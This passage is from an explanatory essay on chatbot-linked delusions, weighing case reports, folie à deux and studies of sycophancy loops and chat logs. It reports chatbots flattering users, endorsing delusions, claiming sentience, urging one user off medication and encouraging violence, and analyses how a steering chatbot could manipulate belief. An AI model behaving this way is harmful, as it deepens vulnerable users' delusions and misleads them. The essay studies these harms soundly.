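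Supporters of induction can point out that this was her first psychosis, it began during a long session with a chatbot, and the chatbot encouraged her delusions in writing. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the formation of her delusions, rather than being only their passive object, as a television might be.

Ms. A's case gives almost as much support to the view that chatbots amplify delusions. She brought up the hidden AI brother herself. She was grieving, sleepless and taking a stimulant, and she said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". In the second episode, her delusions returned largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. By then OpenAI had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues accept that this episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role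 was more coincidental than causal.

The relapse suggests that lost sleep and a stimulant could make Ms. A psychotic without much help from a chatbot. But she had already held the belief about her brother once, so its return is weak evidence about how she first became convinced of it. The logs suggest that both she and ChatGPT contributed, since she had the idea and ChatGPT gave her reasons to think it was technically feasible.

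### Yudkowsky and Soares on conduct and victims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting advanced AI development, write in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that many of the people in these cases had no history of mental illness or worrying risk factors. They add that many of those already in treatment developed symptoms unlike any they had had before. They conclude that AI is inducing psychosis in some people who were not about to have an episode anyway.

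In their main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man named John who agrees that it is wrong to inflame psychosis, even in people prone to it, and that telling such people they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. John then tells his vulnerable friends exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, and that his friends' vulnerability doesn't change this. They argue that a chatbot deserves the same distrust if it can explain why it shouldn't flatter a delusional person but flatters one anyway.

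Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about the chatbot's conduct, so their book is a poor source for the claim that chatbots are master manipulators. They describe the cases as only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AIs might manipulate healthy people as they become more capable. They also think current models show no sign of a strategy. They remark that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

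Even the small amount may be an overestimate, because their cases come from the press and are a mixed group. In one, which looks like induction, a mechanic was using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation until it told him that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life. In another, a woman already had a psychotic illness, schizophrenia, which was under control until ChatGPT persuaded her to stop her medication. In a third, a man changed his diet on ChatGPT's advice, developed a rare illness as a result, and arrived at the emergency room paranoid. He seems to be the patient with bromide poisoning whom Pierre and colleagues mention. The chatbot may well have caused his psychosis, but through bad dietary advice rather than by persuading him of a delusion.

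### Why the same beliefs keep coming back

Another argument for induction is that the same few themes recur in the beliefs of people who have never met. These users believe that an AI has awakened, that they woke it, and that they and the AI share a mission. Spirals and recursion are also common themes, for instance in Adele Lopez's study of AI personas. The argument goes that if chatbots only mirrored their users, the beliefs should be as varied as the users, and that if the users did not bring these themes, the models must have supplied them.

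Brooks now helps run a support group called the Human Line, and some of its members' stories fit this pattern. Joe Alary, a man in his 50s from Etobicoke, wanted to build a caring digital assistant like the one in the film *Her*. His project had nothing to do with physics, but according to Milton, the chatbot he named AImee convinced him that he was on his way to a grand unified theory. Another member's husband came to believe that he was a visionary quantum physicist chosen by God.

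But users and chatbots draw on the same culture. Millions of people know films about conscious machines, popular books on quantum physics and New Age writing, all of which are presumably in the models' training data too. Amateurs were proposing new theories of physics and biology long before chatbots existed. Scott Alexander's relative apparently had his theory, which uses quantum physics to repair Darwinism, years before he had a chatbot to discuss it with.

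People also tend to build delusions from whatever is around them, as they did with radio and television, so someone who spends 10 hours a day talking to an AI may unsurprisingly conclude that it is alive. Brooks raised the subject himself by asking ChatGPT whether it was self-aware. It replied that it was not, at least in the human sense, but that it was "us aware" and close to sentient.

Selection probably adds to the resemblance. People who recognize themselves in Brooks's story are the most likely to join his group, and a journalist who has written about one supposedly awakened chatbot will hear from readers who have had similar experiences.

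These replies explain awakened AIs and grand physical theories fairly well, but they explain spirals and recursion less well, because it would be odd for so many people to come up with those independently. Still, the spiral is an old spiritual symbol and recursion is a basic idea in programming, so both are part of the culture that users share. Users also copy phrases and prompts from one another online. The argument would be much stronger if the chatbot used these words first, with people who had never seen them in other users' posts.

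If models introduce the same themes, such as spirals, to thousands of people, then they add content of their own, as the induction view claims. But this repetition seems to be a habit. A skilled persuader would adapt the story to each person's particular weakness, so the results would differ a great deal from one person to the next. The more this repetition supports the induction view, the less it suggests that the model picks its conclusions to suit the listener.

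### How much persuasive power induction would imply

If chatbots can produce beliefs that users did not hold, they are stronger persuaders than the amplification view implies. Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi and within nine days was warning intelligence agencies. Torres changed his medication and stopped seeing his family. Both acted on their beliefs in ways that harmed them, though ChatGPT communicated with them only through text.

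However, both men liked what they were coming to believe. Brooks had told ChatGPT that he always felt destined for something greater, and ChatGPT told him that he had found it. We can't tell from these cases whether ChatGPT could have convinced him of something dull or humiliating. Nobody chose what the men would come to believe, either. OpenAI gained nothing from Brooks's letters to the National Security Agency, and the letters served no known purpose of ChatGPT's.

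These stories come closest to a fair contest on Brooks's last day, when ChatGPT defended the theory against Gemini for half an hour and lost, even though Brooks had trusted it for nearly three weeks. Brooks had earlier believed it over his brother, who had known him all his life but couldn't rebut the mathematics point by point. Gemini isn't a reliable corrective, since Yudkowsky and Soares note that New York Times journalists later got it to behave the same way ChatGPT had. But its success does suggest that ChatGPT's influence on Brooks depended on the absence of a well-informed opponent he was willing to listen to.

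The claim that chatbots can do this to healthy people depends heavily on those people having no known history. Apart from Ms. A's case, the evidence for this comes mostly from the people affected, their relatives and their lawyers. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports on a Wisconsin man who spent more than 60 days in hospital and who, according to his lawsuit, had no previous diagnosis. *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes the suit of Michael Lines, who says ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania and persisted when he told it he feared he was delusional. Plaintiffs have a reason to present themselves as previously healthy, and no court has yet tested either account, though both may be true.

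Pierre and colleagues write that a careful clinical interview of such people might find mild or undiagnosed disorders, a family history of psychosis, recent stress, lost sleep, cannabis or caffeine use, belief in the paranormal, or a willingness to suspend disbelief. A doctor could find at least one of these in almost any adult. If they all count as predispositions, the claim that chatbots affect only predisposed people offers little reassurance.

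Some of ChatGPT's many users would have had a first psychotic episode anyway, but even a known predisposition doesn't show where a belief came from. If a psychiatrist found that Brooks had a mild, undiagnosed bipolar disorder, that might explain why he slept so little and felt so important, but not why he thought he had broken the world's encryption. That idea came up when ChatGPT answered his question about what to try next.

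## The view that user and chatbot build the belief together

Allan Brooks's belief that he had broken the world's encryption depended on both him and ChatGPT. He lacked the mathematics to reach it alone, and ChatGPT would have been very unlikely to suggest it to someone asking for a recipe. On the third view, most chatbot-linked delusions form this way, through an exchange in which each reply shapes the next message. Psychiatrists have long known that a similar process can occur between two people.

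### Folie à deux

The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret coined the term *folie à deux*, "madness for two", in 1877. In their description, as summarized in *Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021), a more active and intelligent person imposes delusions on a more passive one. The two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is plausible enough to pass from one to the other.

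Later psychiatrists divided the condition into four subtypes. In imposed psychosis, the one Lasègue and Falret had described, a mentally sound partner accepts the delusion without resistance and gives it up when the pair are separated. In simultaneous psychosis, two close and predisposed people develop the same delusion at the same time, usually after a trigger. In communicated psychosis, the partner resists the delusion for a long time but then keeps it after separation. In induced psychosis, someone who already has delusions also takes on another person's.

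The current American diagnostic manual does not use these subtypes, but they match the positions in the dispute about chatbots fairly well. The induction view describes imposed psychosis, with the chatbot as the dominant partner. Simultaneous psychosis is closer to the joint view, because neither partner starts with the delusion.

Doctors separate the pair as a treatment, and sometimes as a test. If the passive partner recovers without drugs, the belief seems to have depended on the other person, but if it persists, the partner may have an illness of their own. *Folie à deux* (Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) describes a mother and her 20-year-old son in Kozhikode, India, who both believed that their neighbors were attacking them with black magic. The mother had been ill for eight years and the son for four. The doctors put them in separate wards and gave the son no medication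 for nearly a week, but his condition got worse. They then had to give him antipsychotics, and he recovered fully within a month. The doctors still classed the psychosis as imposed, although they accepted that mother and son might share a genetic predisposition.

A recovery can be just as hard to interpret. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* describes twins who had lived together since birth. One sister's delusions subsided soon after each separation while the other's persisted, so the case report classes the first sister as the recipient in an imposed psychosis. But she had carried a diagnosis of schizophrenia for 10 years, so she didn't fit the textbook definition, in which the recipient is mentally sound. She may be typical, since *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005 and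 found that the two partners were more alike than psychiatrists had thought in their susceptibility to mental illness and their personal and family histories.

So recovery after separation is decent evidence about what kept a belief going, but weaker evidence about who started it or whether the recipient was healthy. Likewise, if a patient improves after giving up a chatbot, the conversations were probably sustaining the delusion, but the patient could still have brought the idea to the chatbot. Often we can't conclude even that much, because doctors change the medication in the same weeks, as they did for the Canadian patient who called his chatbot Noah.

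Delusions also very rarely spread from one person to another. Many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never share their beliefs, and Suresh Kumar and colleagues conclude that psychotic symptoms are almost never contagious except under special conditions, above all social isolation. This is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot could talk a healthy, socially connected person into a delusion. But a relative with schizophrenia usually insists on their own delusion, while a chatbot helps develop the user's idea, which the user probably finds much easier to accept.

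### Where the comparison with a chatbot fails

Augustin and colleagues think folie à deux is useful only as a metaphor. In the classic form, a dominant partner passes on a fully formed delusion. A chatbot has no delusion to pass on, because it holds no beliefs and cannot become psychotic. It also isn't part of the user's social world, as a mother or sister is. In both cases, though, the beliefs drift because nobody in the conversation objects.

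The separation test also gives an odd result for chatbots. If we take the user away and open a new chat with no memory of the old one, the chatbot normally no longer expresses the delusion. By the psychiatrists' criterion, the chatbot would be the passive partner and the user the dominant one. That fits the amplification view but overlooks what the chatbot added. In the hospital case that Bhutani and Huremovic report, a 47-year-old woman and her mother both feared for their lives and thought the room was bugged. Control of the conversation moved back and forth between them, and the psychiatrists could not work out whose delusion it had been first, though with a chatbot, the chat log can at least record who said what.

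### A feedback loop between user and model

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the process "bidirectional belief amplification". A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If a user writes that her colleagues are plotting against her, that claim becomes part of the text the next reply has to fit. A reply that fits it gives her another reason to believe it, and she writes her next message with more confidence. The model doesn't change, but the conversation it responds to becomes steadily more paranoid.

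People contribute their own biases. They give too much weight to information that fits what they already think, and they reason toward conclusions that comfort them. They also treat confident, fluent speech as a sign of knowledge. This is sensible with other people but much less so with a chatbot, whose confidence has little to do with whether it is right. Dohnány's team includes two psychiatrists who have seen similar dynamics in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The team discloses that three members work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind.

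To test the idea, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch, and the employee's level of paranoia varied between runs. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted 10 turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.374 for the chatbot's effect on the simulated user and 0.450 for the simulated user's effect on the chatbot.

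The result is good evidence that the chatbot adapts to a paranoid user, which is one half of the loop. GPT-4o-mini did so within 10 turns. It is poor evidence that the user adapts to the chatbot in turn, because the "user" was also a language model, and language models tend to go along with whatever they read. Some of the chatbots had also been told to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

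Augustin and colleagues offer a more detailed version, the "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. They argue that three features of chatbots combine to produce it. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved toward the model's style gradually. Another study of about 8,000 conversations with older models found that chatbots adapted to users more than users did to them. In one media report, Gemini usually wrote a man long replies, but when he panicked because he thought his AI partner had vanished, it answered in sentences as short as his own.

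Augustin and colleagues call the second feature hyperpersonalized generation, meaning that the chatbot makes new content out of the user's own history and ideas. The man who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for hidden messages also told it that his mother had become angry when he switched off a printer they shared. ChatGPT reportedly suggested that her reaction was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". It took the incident and the suspicion from him and added an interpretation that turned an ordinary family quarrel into evidence.

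The third factor, sycophancy, is probably the most important. Augustin and colleagues cite early evidence that sycophantic replies make people more certain of their beliefs, and other work suggesting that models are more sycophantic when users state a belief with more certainty and in the first person. If both findings hold up, a user's certainty makes the model more likely to agree, which in turn makes the user more certain.

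Each feature has its own evidence, but nobody has shown that they combine to produce delusions. The spiral also doesn't explain why so few users are affected. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot encounters all three features, so the difference must lie largely in who the users are, how long they talk, or what they talk about.

### Osler's claim that people hallucinate with AI

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, goes further than the psychiatrists. People usually say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes something up. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that people can also hallucinate with a chatbot. She means this literally, though she uses "hallucinate" loosely to cover false beliefs and memories as well as false perceptions.

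Osler's argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools and people we rely on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory. Some philosophers conclude that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree, depending on how much someone trusts a tool, how often they use it, and how closely it fits them. Other people can play the same role, as when a long-married couple piece together a holiday that neither fully remembers.

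Osler then gives Otto a chatbot in place of the notebook. Otto asks it for his favorite places in New York, and the chatbot introduces an error by including a museum that does not exist. He then "remembers" the museum and goes looking for it. Osler thinks the false memory belongs to the whole process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the chatbot.

In her main case, the user introduced the belief. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika. He told Sarai he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*. Sarai said it was impressed, called his plan "very wise" and said it still loved him. Doctors later judged that he was psychotic.

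Osler thinks Sarai mattered in two ways. It was a tool for storing and working out a plan, as a journal might have been, and it was something like another person, who seemed to share Chail's world. People check what is real with other people, as when someone who hears a ringing noise asks their partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot can appear to give this confirmation even though it can't hear anything. Psychiatrists have long observed that patients often don't act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that Sarai's apparent agreement helped Chail act on his.

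The theory explains why a chatbot's agreement might feel like more than agreement, but there is little evidence for the theory's social part. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment on general-knowledge questions in which people's willingness to change their minds depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. That suggests people treat a chatbot more as an expert than as a friend, at least on factual questions. The result could be different for delusions, which are often about the user's own life.

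The theory also doesn't settle who contributed what, even if we agree that a delusion is spread across a person and a chatbot. In Chail's case, the published exchanges suggest that he brought in the Sith and that Sarai mostly approved. That looks like amplification, even if the theory describes it as distributed cognition. Osler's own account of the chatbot's role also suggests amplification. In her example, she tells Claude that her mother is hiding an inheritance in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts this as true and suggests hiring a lawyer. She writes that the chatbot helps to construct reality, but "within the structure of a reality that I have myself already prescribed".

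She also compares chatbots with cults in *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (Nautilus, 2026). Members of a cult have their own perspectives and contact with the world, even when they reinforce each other's false beliefs. With a chatbot, the user is always at the center of the conversation. A cult also wants recruits to accept its doctrines, while a chatbot will usually help a user develop a quite different one if the user prefers it.

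### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

These theories describe a loop but don't show how strong it could be. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a loop mathematically. The simulated user is a Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She has no illness and no bias toward comforting conclusions.

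The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the model the claim is true, but neither the user nor the chatbot knows this. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, which are like the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
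3. The chatbot decides what to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim, true or invented, will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The sycophancy rate π runs from 0, for a chatbot that never flatters, to 1, for one that always does. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70% for a range of leading models. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π, in steps of 0.1. Each user started with 50% confidence in the falsehood, and they counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if her confidence ever reached 99%.

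With an impartial chatbot, almost no users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. The rate was significantly higher even at a π of 0.1, and it kept rising with π. At a π of 1, when the chatbot is always sycophantic, half the users became certain of the falsehood and the other half became just as certain of the truth. Such a chatbot gives no real information about vaccines, so the outcome depends on what each user happens to say, especially early on. If a user's first remark is that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot agrees, her belief that they are dangerous rises to 60%, and she becomes more likely to say it again. In the model, about three in four users who start this way end up certain of the falsehood.

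Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made random false claims regardless of the user's opinion. It deluded some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. So false information explains only part of the effect. The rest comes from the loop, in which the user's statements determine what evidence she gets next.

### Limiting the chatbot to the truth, or warning the user

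A second set of simulations tested whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would prevent delusions. The sycophantic chatbot could report only true facts, but it could still choose which one to report. Fewer users became deluded, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at a π of 0.1.

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief just by selecting which headline to report. Each headline has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety, so the chance that at least one of the two points to danger is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A truthful sycophant can therefore support a worried user in 64% of rounds, while an impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. If π is 1, a user who is more than about 71% convinced that vaccines are dangerous will on average become more convinced, though she hears nothing false. With an impartial chatbot, she would on average move back toward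 the truth, however convinced she was.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She works out its sycophancy rate, π, from its replies while she learns about vaccines. The warning helped a great deal, lowering the delusion rate at every value of π, but the rate remained significantly above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The delusion rate declined when π exceeded 0.6, because the user can tell that the chatbot nearly always agrees and stops learning anything from it.

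Surprisingly, a warned user was more likely to become delusional when the sycophant was also limited to the truth than when it could lie, presumably because a careful choice of true facts is harder to detect than lies. The rate of delusion was still lower than for an unwarned user, but it was significantly above the baseline whenever π was 0.2 or higher.

The warned user is a more convincing test of rationality than the first user, who reasons perfectly but never suspects that the chatbot might be flattering her. Real users fall between the two. Eugene Torres and Brooks both came to suspect sycophancy but kept talking to their chatbots, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that awareness is not enough to protect users.

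The model represents only one question with two possible answers, so the chatbot can strengthen a belief but can't introduce a new one. The model has no equivalent of the idea that the printer was a surveillance asset, or of the suggestion that Brooks try his theory on encryption. Despite its title, the paper therefore studies amplification, and it shows that amplification alone can make a rational person certain. The paper doesn't establish that this is what happens to patients, who also lose sleep and stop seeing their friends.

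### From 1% to 99%

The model also lets us work out how much agreement a false belief needs. A fact that points to danger has a 3/5 chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Each message that supports the falsehood therefore multiplies the user's odds on it by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each message that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. If *n* is the number of messages for the falsehood minus the number against it, then

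final odds = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

A belief of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If each net confirmation multiplies the odds by 1.5, a user who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, needs 12 to get there, because 1.5¹² is about 130. For a user who starts at 1%, the odds must rise 9,801-fold, which takes 23 net confirmations, few enough to fit in one evening's conversation. Someone who had barely entertained an idea therefore needs only about twice as many confirmations as someone who was evenly divided.

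Most people, if pressed, would give a small probability to many strange ideas, including that a pattern of numbers is a message. A persuader who could raise someone's confidence in any of these ideas from 1% to certainty would not need to introduce new ones.

But a sycophantic chatbot is very unlikely to make the user in the model certain of the falsehood if she starts with only a 1% belief in it. At that level, she voices the false idea about once in a hundred turns. In the other 99 she says that vaccines are safe, and the chatbot agrees, so her belief in the falsehood quickly shrinks toward zero. The table gives the chance that an always-sycophantic chatbot (π = 1) makes a user certain of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues report the figure for a user who starts at 50%, and the others follow from the same rules.

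| Starting belief in the falsehood | Net confirmations needed to reach 99% | Chance of reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 1 in 2 |
| 20% | 15 | about 1 in 75 |
| 10% | 17 | about 1 in 4,400 |
| 1% | 23 | less than 1 in a trillion |

Ruth, the bookkeeper who thought there was a one in five chance that the numbers on her invoices were meant for her, would be in the second row. A purely sycophantic chatbot would talk her out of the idea about 74 times in 75 by agreeing with her doubts.

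Real people don't choose their topics in proportion to their beliefs, however. Ruth brings up the numbers on her invoices because they fascinate her, even though she thinks they probably mean nothing. Suppose that a user at 1% raises the false idea in three turns out of four, and the chatbot supports whatever she raises. She then gains an average of half a confirmation per turn and reaches 99% after about 46 turns. Her path in this version depends on how much the idea preoccupies her, which it could do long before she believed it. This may be the most realistic way for a sycophantic chatbot to turn a passing thought into a conviction, and it would help explain why hours of nightly conversation are so common in the reported cases.

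### Sycophancy and steering

A steering chatbot would choose the conclusion itself. In the same model, it would report evidence in every round that vaccines are dangerous, whatever the user said. Every unwarned user who started with a 1% belief that vaccines are dangerous would reach 99% after 23 messages. None would need to be fascinated by the idea or even mention it.

A warning about sycophancy might not help against a steering chatbot. A warned user detects flattery by noticing that replies follow her opinions. A steering chatbot would contradict her nearly every time she said vaccines were safe, so she could easily conclude that it was honest. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues found that at sycophancy rates of 0.8 and above, their warned user did no better against a chatbot that made random false claims than against a flatterer, because the random claims were harder to spot.

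Steering users would be much harder in practice than in the model, where the user gives every message the same weight. Real people trust a source less when it keeps contradicting them, and they can close the window. Sycophancy avoids this problem because the chatbot meets no resistance, but for the same reason it gives no control over what the user ends up believing. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a known one in economics, in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to present, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But the prosecutor wants convictions, while the sycophantic chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of either answer. When users start out thinking both answers equally likely, it makes as many of them certain of the truth as of the falsehood.

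Real chatbots also contribute ideas, so the direction a user takes is not entirely the user's own. If Ruth asked what the numbers meant, a chatbot might suggest a clerical habit, a spiritual sign and a coded message, then elaborate on whichever she chose. If she pursued the code, she would be choosing an idea that the chatbot had supplied.

This process could take Ruth from a hunch to complete certainty, but a persuader could not rely on it to make her believe in a foreign intelligence service rather than a clerical habit or a message from God. Another user with the same chatbot and the same invoices might become certain of something useless to the persuader.

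## Who leads whom in the conversations

Ruth is invented, so the writer decides who first mentioned a coded message. For real users, the best evidence of who raised an idea first is the chat log. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

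The researchers ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 that asked volunteers to upload their chats. More logs came through the Human Line, the support group that Allan Brooks helps run, and journalists referred some of the participants. The team left out logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no sign of delusion. That left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2025. Two people's logs account for nearly half of the messages. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

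Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a message might do. Some cover the chatbot's behavior, such as claiming to have feelings or telling the user that an idea has grand significance, and others cover the user's, such as expressing romantic interest or suicidal thoughts. A Gemini model then labeled every message, using the three messages before it as context.

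More than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, according to the paper's introduction, though a caption gives the figure as more than 70%. The most common sign was praise or encouragement, at 65%. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, while chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of theirs.

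The last two figures show whether users or chatbots made more delusional claims, but not who made them first, so they don't establish that the chatbots were leading. A chatbot's reply is usually longer than the message it answers, which leaves more room for a delusional claim. A user who types "go on" has said nothing delusional, even if the next reply is full of delusional claims.

Even so, logs are far better evidence than recollections. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 written reports that the Human Line had collected from affected users and people close to them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports, but only 50 of those mentioned that the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The true share with validation is probably much higher, because the reports were brief and people left things out.

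### Who had the idea first

None of the 28 codes marks whether an idea is new to the conversation, so nobody has counted how often the user or the chatbot introduced one. The closest evidence is in the short summaries Moore and colleagues wrote of each log, which include examples of both users and chatbots introducing ideas.

In several logs, the user seems to have led the conversation. One user asked the chatbot to list the powers "I have currently in my body", and it agreed that the user had them. A second discussed mental health problems with a chatbot and eventually gave it a lot of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. A third invented a form of mysticism while writing stories about the cosmos, then asked the chatbot to play a prophet.

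In other logs the chatbot supplied the central idea. One user came to believe there was a way to see into the future because the chatbot had explained some physics wrongly. Another, who had no particular theory in mind, asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together.

The best evidence for induction comes from a user who argued back. This person cited articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence that AI was not becoming sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". The chatbot seems to have overcome the user's doubts as well as agreed with their hopes. But the summary of the case is only two sentences long, and people sometimes raise objections because they want to hear them answered,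 as Brooks may have done.

In some logs, neither the user nor the chatbot clearly leads. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality from one conversation to the next. The user pasted the chatbot's message into many conversations and kept revising it, until the chatbot announced that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user started the project, but the chatbot introduced the claim that something had come to life.

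Moore and colleagues also measured how often one kind of message follows another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, which is consistent with echoing the user. But it was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, which goes beyond returning the user's affection. Both ratios are probably somewhat inflated, because the baseline includes all conversations and a romantic conversation tends to be romantic throughout.

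The same mixture appears in the most alarming exchanges. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. He already wanted revenge, but the chatbot apparently introduced the idea of resurrecting her. It is unclear how common such replies were. The paper gives both 17% and 33% as the share of violent messages that chatbots encouraged. When human raters checked ten messages that the labeling model had flagged as encouraging violence, a majority of raters agreed with the label on only three.

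### Four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of logs to estimate how strongly each side moves the other. They reduced each message to a single label, whether or not it endorsed a delusion, and asked how well earlier labels predict later ones. A delusional message can make another more likely along four paths:

- from the chatbot to the user
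- from the user to the chatbot
- from the user to the user's own later messages
- from the chatbot to its own later messages

If chatbots only echo their users, a chatbot's messages should have no influence on what the user writes next. Adding them to the user's own earlier messages would then not improve predictions of the user's next message.

The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a message is delusional. Logarithms are convenient because several influences can simply be added together. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and adding 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. For a typical user,

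log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + 1.25 × (chatbot's recent delusions) + 1.01 × (user's own recent delusions)

The influence of each past delusion fades as the conversation continues. Its half-life is the number of turns it takes to halve, counting only the turns of whoever is being influenced. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages.

The table gives Mehta and colleagues' estimates for the four paths. The values in the next-message column follow from the strength and the half-life, because each influence in the model fades a little before it first takes effect.

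| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds of the next | Average influence over all messages (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

Users influence chatbots strongly but briefly. When nothing delusional has come before, a typical chatbot in these logs has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises that to about 21%. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises a typical user's chance of sending a delusional message from about 5% to 8%. The chatbot's effect starts smaller but fades more slowly, and by the third turn it is larger than the user's.

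Averaged over whole conversations, the chatbots influenced the users more than the users influenced the chatbots (0.38 against 0.24), though the margins of error overlap. This is mainly because the chatbots made many more delusional statements. A single delusional message had more influence when it came from the user. Summed over all later turns, a user's delusional message added about 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds of making a delusional statement, while a chatbot's added about 0.9 to the user's.

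Mehta and colleagues tested the echo theory by removing the path from chatbot to user and fitting the model again. The predictions got clearly worse. The standard test statistic was 2,988, when about 8 would have been enough to reject the simpler model. This is good evidence against a pure echo, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's influence is large, because with some 181,000 user messages even a slight influence would pass the test. In the model, even an endless run of delusional replies would directly multiply the user's odds by only about 2.5, although the user's own statements would then raise them further.

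### The chatbot's influence on itself

The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was by far the largest influence on average. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier delusional statements had multiplied the odds of another by at least 7.4. Users' earlier delusional statements had an effect this large on fewer than 3% of their own messages.

This makes sense because each reply has to fit the whole conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. Once the chatbot has told a user that they have discovered a new branch of mathematics, its next reply has to continue from there. It may keep talking about the discovery even when the user changes the subject or has a moment of doubt. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has stopped. The Bayesian model of sycophancy doesn't include this effect, because its chatbot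 responds only to the user's latest remark.

The flywheel may partly explain why Gemini gave Brooks a straight answer in a new chat, where no earlier replies had endorsed his theory.

A chatbot that persists in this way does more than reflect the user, because a reflection would change as soon as the user did. Its influence on its own later messages is not persuasion, but it keeps the delusion in front of the user for longer, which probably increases the user's preoccupation more than their conviction.

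### Prediction and cause

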